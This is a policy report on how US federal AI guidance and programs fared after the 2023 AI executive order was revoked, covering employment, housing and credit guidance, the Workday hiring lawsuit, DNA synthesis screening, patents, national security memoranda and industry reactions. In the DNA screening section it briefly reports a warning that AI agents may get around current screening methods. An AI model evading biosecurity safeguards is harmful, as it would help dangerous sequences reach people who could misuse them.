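The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, removed a set of AI documents from its website on 27 January 2025 (Cullen, *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*, 28 January 2025). According to the law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), the removed documents included a May 2022 paper on disability law, with tips for workers, and a May 2023 paper on Title VII.

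The EEOC had published both papers before Biden signed the 2023 order, so on a plain reading the review Trump ordered on 23 January did not cover them. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* reports that the EEOC took down its references to AI bias while reviewing them in line with Trump's AI policy. The AI orders therefore seem to have prompted the removal without requiring it. The commission's new leaders later turned away from disparate-impact cases, so they would probably have withdrawn the Title VII paper anyway.

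The EEOC does not appear to have published a notice rescinding either paper. It left up a page called "Artificial Intelligence and the ADA", which the National Law Review found had a video and links that no longer worked. An employer who looked there could not tell whether the EEOC had changed its reading of the law or only stopped giving advice.

In April 2024, the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) published a guide for federal contractors that use AI in hiring. BABL AI's *Federal Contractors Navigate AI in Employment Decisions* notes that the guide was a response to Biden's AI order. OFCCP told contractors that they remained responsible for discrimination by software they bought. By 28 January 2025, the department had taken down advice on AI and workplace discrimination, apparently including this guide.

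Trump's revocation of the 1965 order on 21 January was another likely cause of the guide's withdrawal. Much of the guide explained duties under that order, and on 24 January the acting labor secretary told OFCCP to stop all work under it. The guide would have needed a major rewrite even if Biden's AI order had survived. OFCCP also enforces statutes that protect veterans and people with disabilities, so it could have kept some of the advice.

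The regulations under the 1965 order lasted much longer than the guide because removing them required a formal rulemaking. The final rule from the Department of Labor (2026) took effect on 26 October 2026, 21 months after Trump revoked the 1965 order.

The Labor Department had also published principles for employers in May 2024 and more detailed best practices that October. It recommended giving workers a say in how employers introduce AI and keeping people involved in important decisions about staff. Most of this was voluntary advice that went beyond the law. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *AI and Workplace Discrimination* describes the EEOC's and Labor Department's AI guidance as either withdrawn or marked as potentially "out of date". That label leaves a document available but warns employers not to rely on it.

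The Labor Department's April 2024 bulletin on wages and hours stated, as Biden had ordered, that employers who track staff with AI must still pay for all hours worked. For example, if software counts only the time someone spends typing, the employer still owes wages for time spent reading or waiting for work. The department does not appear to have formally rescinded the bulletin, but its standing is unclear. The duty to pay comes from the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938.

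The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had issued two papers under Biden's order, one on tenant screening and one on online advertising, both dated 29 April 2024. When it released them, HUD (2024) stressed that landlords and tenant-screening companies must comply with the Fair Housing Act even if AI does the screening. In the screening paper, HUD (2024) accepted that landlords have a legitimate interest in finding tenants who will pay their rent, and recommended ways to screen applicants fairly. In the advertising paper, HUD warned that targeted online ads could illegally exclude protected groups even if nobody intended it, according to NAHRO's *HUD Withdraws Eight Fair Housing Notices*.

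HUD withdrew the advertising paper on 17 September 2025. The memo *Notice of the Withdrawal of FHEO Guidance Documents* (Gibbs, 2025) cited two of Trump's general orders on deregulation but neither of his AI orders. John Gibbs, a senior HUD official, wrote that the department would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The memo also withdrew papers on assistance animals and on people with limited English, so AI was probably not the reason HUD withdrew the advertising paper.

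HUD gave public notice more than six months later, in its *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026). The notice listed eight documents, again including the advertising paper but not the tenant screening paper. HUD announced the withdrawal of 13 more documents in July 2026, and the list in Williams (2026), *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*, does not include the screening paper either.

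Neither list names the screening paper, but HUD may still have effectively withdrawn it. According to Beverly and Howard's *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates*, an article for a landlords' association, HUD told its fair housing staff on 16 September 2025 to focus on intentional discrimination and rescinded all guidance that did not fit this instruction. HUD had released the screening paper with a reminder that the act also covers unjustified discriminatory effects, so staff could treat at least part of the paper as rescinded.

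The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew 67 guidance documents at once on 12 May 2025, through a Federal Register notice, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Three of the documents in the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website, dealt with algorithms:

- The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they must give specific reasons for denying credit even if a complex algorithm made the decision.
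- Circular 2023-03 added that lenders could not just tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it did not reflect the real one.
- Circular 2024-06 explained that employers who buy background reports or algorithmic scores on workers may have to follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which includes rules on consent and on notice before a decision against the worker.

The CFPB issued the two circulars on credit before Biden's order, though the Federal Register did not print the second until April 2024. Biden had not asked for the third. The bureau also gave general reasons for withdrawing them. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, its position was that even lawful guidance should be withdrawn, and reissued only if needed to reduce compliance burdens. HUD used almost the same reasoning four months later.

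The White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is also older than the 2023 order. The Office of Science and Technology Policy published it in October 2022 as a nonbinding statement of five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Biden's order drew on it for the safeguards on federal agencies' use of AI. Trump does not appear to have formally rescinded the Blueprint. It was removed from the White House website when he took office, as a departing president's pages normally are, and the National Archives keeps a copy.

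| Document and date | Main advice | Did the 2023 order call for it? | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC paper on disability law and AI, with tips for workers, May 2022 | Make accommodations for applicants whom software might unfairly screen out | No | Removed from website, 27 January 2025 | Review in line with Trump's AI policy |
| CFPB Circular 2022-03, on credit denials, 2022 | Give specific reasons, however complex the algorithm | No | Formally withdrawn, 12 May 2025 | General policy of limiting guidance |
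| White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022 | Follow five principles when designing and using automated systems | No | Left the White House website, January 2025; no known rescission | None known |
| EEOC paper on Title VII and AI, May 2023 | Check whether hiring software selects some groups much less often | No | Removed from website, 27 January 2025 | Review in line with Trump's AI policy |
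| CFPB Circular 2023-03, on sample forms, September 2023 | Give the real reason for a denial, even if it is not on the form | No | Formally withdrawn, 12 May 2025 | General policy of limiting guidance |
| Labor Department guide for federal contractors, April 2024 | Test hiring software and take responsibility for a vendor's tools | Yes | Apparently removed from website by 28 January 2025 | None known |
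| Labor Department bulletin on wages and hours, April 2024 | Pay for all hours worked, whatever the software records | Yes | No known formal rescission; standing unclear | None known |
| HUD paper on tenant screening, April 2024 | Screen on relevant facts and check that the software complies with the law | Yes | On neither HUD list of withdrawn papers; standing unclear | None known |
| HUD paper on digital advertising, April 2024 | Do not let targeting exclude protected groups from housing ads | Yes | Formally withdrawn, 17 September 2025 | Deregulation orders and HUD's policy of limiting guidance |
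| Labor Department AI principles and best practices, May and October 2024 | Consult workers, oversee important decisions and protect workers' data | Yes | Withdrawn or marked as potentially out of date; no known formal notice | None known |
| CFPB Circular 2024-06, on scores for hiring, October 2024 | Follow credit-reporting law when buying scores on workers | No | Formally withdrawn, 12 May 2025 | General policy of limiting guidance |

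Of the five documents that Biden's order called for, only the advertising paper appears to have a formal withdrawal notice, and HUD did not mention the AI orders in that notice.

### An example: the EEOC's hiring paper

In its 2023 paper, the EEOC advised employers to check whether an AI tool selects some groups much less often than others. It offered the four-fifths rule as a first test. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate may be a sign of disparate impact.

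Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a résumé filter passes 100 of the men and 35 of the women to a recruiter. The selection rates are 50% for men and 35% for women, and the ratio between them is:

35% ÷ 50% = 0.70

This is below 0.80, so the employer should look more closely. The filter would have met the rule if it had passed at least 40 women.

The rule is rough because it compares pass rates without accounting for the number of applicants. If five of ten men and three of ten women passed, the ratio would be 0.60, which fails the rule, but a difference of two people could easily be chance. If 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women passed, the ratio would be 0.84, which meets the rule, but chance would almost never produce such a large gap. The EEOC warned employers that meeting the rule did not guarantee that a tool was lawful.

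The EEOC suggested that before buying a tool, employers ask the vendor whether it had tested the tool for unequal selection rates. An employer could still be liable if the vendor's assurances were wrong. If the tool had an unequal effect, the employer was to reduce that effect or choose another tool. The EEOC also encouraged further checks once the tool was in use.

Most of this advice remains sensible because of Title VII. A disparate-impact case under the statute has up to three steps. First, the applicants must show that a particular practice causes an unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for instance because the filter's scores predict job performance. Even if the employer shows this, the applicants can win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with a less unequal effect. The women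 in the example could use the same figures in court today.

The four-fifths rule also survived the paper's removal, because it comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The EEOC now plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's regulatory agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. As of early December 2026, the EEOC does not appear to have published the final action.

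The EEOC's plan leaves other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. However, the Labor Department had already removed them from its contractor regulations in an August 2026 rule, as HR Daily Advisor's *DOL Guts OFCCP Regulations* explains. Employers could also lose the guidelines' description of how to prove that a selection test is job-related.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known private lawsuit over AI in hiring has continued despite these changes. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and employers rejected him every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in Northern California, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Bloomberg Government's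 *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC had supported Mobley at that stage, citing guidance it later deleted.

On 16 May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. The ruling came less than four months after the EEOC removed its papers and about three weeks after the order on disparate impact. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, stressed in *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* that employers could face claims over AI screening tools even if the bias was unintentional.

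In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have read the law this way. Lin let the age claim continue in an order of 6 March. The lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought press accounts made too much of the order and summed up its effect as "not much, carry on". The docket in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* shows that Lin also kept claims under California law in June and refused to allow an early appeal in July.

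More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to refuse Mobley's request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says it makes none of the hiring decisions and that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence its AI scored them. It says 112 employers in the case had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

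No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated, and the company denies that it did (ITPro, *‘The claims in the suit are false’*). The age claim could also fail on appeal if a higher court accepts Workday's reading of the statute. But neither the withdrawal of the guidance nor Trump's order on disparate impact enabled Workday to get the case dismissed.

### State and local laws

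State and local governments have added duties of their own. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from defending against discrimination claims by arguing that AI made the decision.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit before employers use certain hiring tools. The audit compares groups' selection rates using the same calculation as the four-fifths example, but the law sets no passing score. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025, an audit by the state comptroller found weaknesses in the city's enforcement, so the law may affect employers less than expected from the fines alone.

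In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump argued that a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to give false results.

### How much the loss matters

Many employment lawyers advised companies to continue as before. The experts Cullen interviewed in January 2025 thought employers should not change their plans, and Husch Blackwell told clients that they were still liable if AI tools disproportionately excluded protected groups. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told TechTarget that the EEOC's papers had helped employers understand how the law applied to AI but had not changed it.

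The same is true in housing and credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires lenders to give specific reasons for a denial if the applicant asks, whatever software they use. HUD acknowledges in its withdrawal notice that people can still sue under the Fair Housing Act within two years. Large companies have lawyers who know this, and copies of the withdrawn guidance are easy to find.

The withdrawal is more likely to affect small employers and job applicants. A company with thirty staff may buy screening software without asking a lawyer, and the EEOC's free paper gave it questions to ask the vendor. Applicants lost tips on how to ask for an accommodation when software tests them. Kim, too, saw the removals as part of a broader change in the government's priorities.

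That change has gone beyond guidance. The EEOC planned to close all its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September 2025 and give filers letters allowing them to sue, according to an internal memo described in Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC’s Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability*. Its enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 prioritizes intentional discrimination, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* reports. In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its disparate-impact regulations and leave the subject to the courts. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objected that rent-screening algorithms can disadvantage poor communities of color without explicit intent.

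The Justice Department has also tried to narrow what counts as disparate impact. It argued in an opinion that hiring procedures are "presumptively job-related", which would shift much of the burden of proof from employers to applicants. Former EEOC leaders replied that this position contradicts decades of Supreme Court decisions, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. The opinion does not bind courts, but employers can cite it.

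Private lawsuits are an imperfect substitute for federal enforcement, as Workday's latest filings illustrate. Rejected applicants often cannot tell whether software scored them, and the data that Mobley's lawyers obtained do not include applicants' ages. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, while an individual usually has to sue to get them.

The retreat from disparate-impact enforcement has therefore probably harmed people affected by biased software more than the loss of the guidance has. The revocation of Biden's AI order contributed little to that retreat, because Trump could have signed the April 2025 order on disparate impact even if the AI order had stayed in force. The retreat will also be harder to reverse. A later EEOC could put the papers back online in a day, but people whose charges the agency closed generally had only 90 days to sue after receiving their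 letters.

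## What became of the old order's technical and scientific work

Most of the technical and scientific work under the 2023 order continued after Trump revoked it, though often under new rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still publishes its guidelines on generative AI, and researchers still get computing time through a pilot program that Biden ordered. The White House replaced Biden's framework for screening synthetic DNA with a stricter policy, and his national security memorandum on AI with a new one. The Patent Office rewrote its guidance on inventions made with AI. An advisory board at the Department of Homeland Security lost all its members on Trump's first day.

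### NIST's guidelines on generative AI

NIST published its supplement on generative AI on 26 July 2024, the deadline set by Biden's order. The supplement, called the Generative AI Profile, covers 12 risks, including confident false answers, leaks of personal data and easier access to information about biological weapons. It suggests about 200 voluntary steps that organizations can take against them.

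The profile was still on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page in 2026. NIST has also kept using the format, and on 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for another profile, on AI in critical infrastructure.

NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In a notice above its online excerpt from the framework, the agency says its tasks include the AI Action Plan's recommendation to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. As of December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published the new version.

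How much the framework changes will depend on how literally NIST takes the recommendation. The passage on prioritizing diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when organizations decide who manages AI risks would clearly have to go. But fairness is one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the plan did not recommend removing it. The plan did not mention the Generative AI Profile either, although one of the 12 risks it covers is the spread of false or misleading content. NIST arranged the profile's suggestions under the framework's headings, so it will probably have to edit both.

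Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The administration can therefore revise it but could not easily abolish it. The profile has a weaker basis, because the specific instruction to write it came from the revoked order. NIST can still justify keeping it as a supplement to a framework that Congress wanted.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

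Biden's order produced the first federal funding rules meant to stop people from ordering the DNA of dangerous viruses. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its screening framework on 29 April 2024. It covered DNA and RNA made to order, as well as benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the Health Department's emergency preparedness office.

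Suppliers had to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, against sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, that length was due to fall to 50 nucleotides in October 2026.

Parts of the framework were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, three months after the revocation, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. On 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which was mainly about risky biological research but also gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

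OSTP missed the 3 August 2025 deadline by a long way. In a letter to OSTP the following June, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained that more than 400 days had passed since Trump's order and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed.

Accounts differ on whether the old framework still applied during the delay. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), a journal article, says the May 2025 order "countermanded" the funding requirements. ASPR's notice said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. The notice fits the order better, because Trump asked for a replacement without canceling the existing version. Still, a supplier had little reason to spend money meeting requirements that OSTP might change within weeks.

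Few people in the field wanted the government to drop screening. In June 2025, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025), a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, recommended that grant recipients buy only from suppliers that had passed an outside assessment. A year later, life scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter published by the trade magazine GEN (*Open Letter*, 2026).

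The White House issued a replacement DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The biggest change is that suppliers can no longer vouch for themselves, as they could under the 2024 framework. They must use screening software that NIST has verified, and NIST will test them with simulated attempts to get dangerous orders through. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, verify their customers' identities and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers must not make a sequence unless a verified screener has authorized it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

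The penalties are also heavier. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

Biosecurity researchers welcomed the policy but pointed to several gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that someone could buy many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that laboratories already own many benchtop machines that the policy does not cover. Drew Endy of Stanford thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time.

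Esvelt's concern is becoming more serious. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, which Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote for the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio, says that new ways of assembling genomes from short pieces have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own. It also warns that AI agents may be able to get around many current screening methods.

The November policy relies on Executive Order 14292 and on agencies' power to set conditions for their grants, so a company that takes no federal money can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. NTI wants Congress to pass a law covering the whole market, and bills to do so are pending in both chambers. A law would also be harder to undo than the policy, which a later president could revise as easily as Trump replaced Biden's.

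### Patents on inventions made with AI

The Patent Office replaced its guidance on AI-assisted inventions in November 2025. It had issued the original in February 2024 because Biden's order told it to explain who counts as the inventor when someone uses AI. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2022, in *Thaler v. Vidal*, that only a human can be an inventor under the Patent Act. The 2024 guidance allowed patents on AI-assisted inventions if at least one person had made a significant contribution to each claim (a numbered statement of what the patent covers). The office judged that contribution using a test from a 1998 case about joint inventors.

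The office rejected that use of the test in its new guidance. It reasoned that AI is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor, and that a test for dividing credit among inventors therefore does not apply to one person working with AI. The office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. Examiners ask the traditional question of whether a person conceived the invention, that is, formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

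Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and the one it proposes works when she makes it. Under the 2024 guidance, she would have needed to show a significant contribution, such as designing her prompt to draw out that particular solution or substantially changing the result. Merely recognizing that the molecule was useful would probably not have been enough. Under the 2025 guidance, she must have conceived the molecule, which may be just as hard to show if its structure first appeared in the model's answer.

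The change may not affect many applications, because the patent office normally presumes that the people an applicant names are the true inventors, and its guidance does not bind courts. The office did not need a president's order to issue either version of the guidance, because the Patent Act already puts it in charge of examining applications. Trump's revocation therefore left it free to keep the 2024 guidance, rewrite it or issue none.

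### The Homeland Security board

The Homeland Security Department's AI Safety and Security Board was supposed to advise on using AI safely in critical infrastructure. Its 22 original members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, along with civil-rights leaders and elected officials. In November 2024, the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, on how AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators should divide responsibility for safety.

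In a memo on 20 January 2025, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, a decision the Homeland Security Act left to him. He did not single out AI; the memo also removed the members of a board that was investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

The act also ends such a committee after two years unless the secretary extends it in writing. The department does not appear to have appointed new members or extended the board, so it probably expired in 2026 without anyone formally abolishing it.

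In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on voluntary agreements with developers, national security risks and the evaluation of foreign AI systems.

### Shared computing for researchers

Training and studying large AI models takes more computing power than most universities can afford. Biden told the National Science Foundation to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers, data and models. The foundation opened the pilot in January 2024. Researchers whose proposals are accepted get time on government supercomputers or on systems that companies provide. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits.

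The foundation planned for the pilot to last two years but has kept it going and supported many more research teams. The AI Action Plan endorsed the program, and in 2025 the foundation asked for proposals to run a permanent operations center.

The foundation can run the pilot under its general power to support research. Congress set up a task force in 2020 to plan such a national resource, but does not appear to have passed a law establishing it permanently. The program therefore depends on yearly budgets and on companies' willingness to keep contributing.

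### The national security memorandum

Biden's order had called for a national security memorandum on AI. The White House issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as NSM-25. Trump kept it for more than sixteen months, then replaced it in June 2026.

The memorandum directed military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and an accompanying framework prohibited certain uses. For example, agencies could not use AI to remove human control over steps critical to a president's decision to launch nuclear weapons, or to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. The memorandum also made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing.

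Before Trump took office, LawAI, a legal think tank, wrote that he could rescind the memorandum on his first day but that national security policy often changes little between administrations. He did not rescind it that day. The rescission order required a review, but the White House announced no result for the memorandum.

Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the list of forbidden uses. Trump acted on his own authority as president and did not mention the 2023 order or the review. He complained that previous administrations had slowed the use of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and made the military dependent on single suppliers.

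NSPM-11 keeps the aim of adopting AI quickly and still requires agencies to test systems and make sure they can control them. It also prohibits censorship and unlawful surveillance, but it has no detailed list of forbidden uses. Instead, it gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, consistent where appropriate with the OMB rules for civilian agencies. Section 3(f) ended the old guidance immediately, so agencies had to rely on their own policies and existing law until the new policy was ready.

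Agencies must now also make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wanted hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed.

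### The chip export rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its January 2025 rule on AI chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not under the 2023 order. The rule required licenses to export advanced AI chips to much of the world. It also restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights, which BIS had not controlled before, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains.

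Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. Many people took this as the end of the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* reported that the department had rescinded it and quoted a statement from Nvidia that called it "revoked".

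BIS had not repealed the rule. The web version of its press release said it had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one. To repeal the rule, the department needed to publish another regulation, and a year later it had not done so.

Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in November 2025 whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and GAO before they take effect. GAO ruled on the two parts of the announcement separately in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May 2026. It held that the act did not apply to the planned rescission because that was not yet a final action. But it found that the decision not to enforce the export rule was a rule, and that the department should have submitted it.

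The department had argued that the press release was only a first step toward a new regulation and a way to tell the public how officials would use their discretion. GAO replied that the instruction to enforcement staff was definite. BIS had not asked for comments on the instruction or made it part of any process that might change it.

GAO also considered whether the instruction was an internal matter, which the act would exempt. It contrasted the case with a 2024 decision about student loans. The Education Department had given borrowers a year without the usual penalties for missed payments, but they still owed the money and interest kept accruing. Exporters got much more relief, because BIS was acting as if the licensing requirements no longer existed.

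The GAO ruling matters mainly because it could help Congress use the act's fast-track procedure to cancel the decision not to enforce the export rule. Canceling the decision would still require Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so the ruling was unlikely to bring the licensing requirements back. GAO did not order BIS to enforce the rule or decide whether the department could lawfully ignore it.

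### What decided whether the work survived

| Work | Legal basis apart from the 2023 order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Supplements a framework that Congress called for in 2020 | Still available; NIST is revising the framework |
| DNA screening framework | Agencies' power to set conditions for grants | Stricter policy replaced it in November 2026 |
| Patent guidance | The Patent Office's powers under the Patent Act | New guidance replaced it in November 2025 |
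| Homeland Security board | The Homeland Security Act, which allows such boards | Lost its members in January 2025; probably lapsed in 2026 |
| Research computing pilot | The National Science Foundation's general powers | Continued and grew |
| National security memorandum | The president's own powers | New memorandum replaced it in June 2026 |
| Chip export rule (not a product of the order) | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | BIS stopped enforcement in May 2025; still on the books a year later |

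A statute protected the order's work only if it required an agency to do something. NIST must have an AI risk framework because Congress required one. The law left advisory boards to the Homeland Security secretary's discretion, so Acting Secretary Huffman could dismiss all the members of the department's AI board.

Industry support helped but was not enough by itself. Companies contribute much of the computing pilot's equipment. Major DNA suppliers favor a law that would cover the whole market, partly because they now compete with firms that skip the safeguards. But having chief executives as members did not save the Homeland Security board, perhaps because their companies had other ways to reach the White House.

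Security concerns best explain why the Trump administration strengthened DNA screening even though Biden's AI order had started it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the policy's momentum to security concerns in both parties, industry support and biosecurity incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cites both Biden's AI order and Trump's order on biological research in its brief supporting a screening bill. Security concerns also made it unlikely that Trump would leave the military without any policy on AI, although they did not preserve the text of Biden's national security memorandum.

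The Generative AI Profile remains available because nobody has withdrawn it, and companies can use it without NIST's help. By contrast, inaction was enough to end the Homeland Security board, which needed a secretary to appoint its members and renew it.

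## How the technology industry reacted

Trade groups that had opposed the 2023 order celebrated when Trump revoked it. But many of the companies they represent had welcomed parts of the order, and in March 2025 several asked the new administration to keep testing AI models and writing technical standards. The companies disagreed most about export controls on AI chips, which did not come from the order. There is little public evidence that the order had slowed the industry or that revoking it increased investment.

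### Large platforms and their trade groups

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed the order from the start. In October 2023 its general counsel, Carl Szabo, called it a "red tape wishlist" that put any AI investment "at risk of being shut down at the whims of government bureaucrats". The order did not give officials that power. When Trump revoked it, NetChoice's chief executive, Steve DelBianco, praised him for repealing "restrictive rules on energy production and AI development", according to Quartz. In October 2025 the group's policy director welcomed the AI Action Plan as a route to a "light-touch national framework" (Hedger, 2025). By June 2026 NetChoice worried that Trump's own testing scheme would not stay voluntary under a later president.

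Other groups had been friendlier to Biden's order. TechNet, a network of technology executives, said in 2023 that it would strengthen American leadership in AI. TechNet's president, Linda Moore, praised the measures on training workers, attracting foreign talent, giving researchers computing power and defending computer networks. Her praise mostly concerned what the government would do for the industry, and she did not mention the reporting duty.

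Meta, Google and Amazon belonged both to NetChoice and to groups that welcomed Executive Order 14110 (Axios, 2023). An association's statement is therefore weak evidence of what any one member thought.

The companies' own statements were more careful. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said in 2023 that the company was reviewing Executive Order 14110 and was confident that its existing practices would "align with its principles". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the order "another critical step forward", according to Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order*. In March 2024, Meta told the Commerce Department that the government should continue its work through NIST and AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House (Meta, 2024). Meta mainly wanted to prevent limits on open-weight models.

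Microsoft's emphasis had changed by 3 January 2025, seventeen days before the revocation. Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025) praised Trump's 2019 order on AI, asked for more money for basic research and warned against "heavy-handed regulations". It neither attacked nor defended Biden's order.

### Business software companies and general business lobbies

Companies that sell software to other businesses were among the warmest supporters of Executive Order 14110 in 2023. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, welcomed the message that the government's own AI would be responsible, according to BigDATAwire (2023). Hugh Gamble of Salesforce told CIO Dive that businesses faced "an AI trust gap" and that he was glad to see the United States trying to close it. Both companies had a commercial reason to support the order, since a cautious bank or hospital is more likely to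 buy AI if it trusts the standards behind it.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents software companies, applauded Trump's replacement order on the day he signed it. In the group's statement, Aaron Cooper praised the order's goals and asked for "clear, consistent rules" at the national level in place of the many state and agency proposals (BSA, 2025). He did not claim that Biden's order had harmed the group's members. BSA's 12 March submission on the Action Plan listed federal agencies' "trustworthy and secure adoption of AI" first among its recommendations (BSA, 2025), a goal that would have fitted easily into Biden's order.

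FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order* reported in 2023 that two other lobbies had mixed views from the beginning. One of them, the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents Adobe, Apple and Google among others, gave the order "top-level support". It was pleased that the review of advanced models focused on serious risks, but thought the duties on companies did not match those risks well. It also objected to Biden encouraging the Federal Trade Commission to look at competition in AI.

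The U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought Executive Order 14110 showed promise. Its main complaint was that agencies' short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time to consult businesses and lead to badly informed rules. The Chamber did not oppose regulation as such, and in its *AI EO Timeline* (2023), Tom Quaadman called for the United States to lead in creating a "risk-based" framework supported by industry standards. In March 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) endorsed the purpose Trump had set for AI policy in Executive Order 14179.

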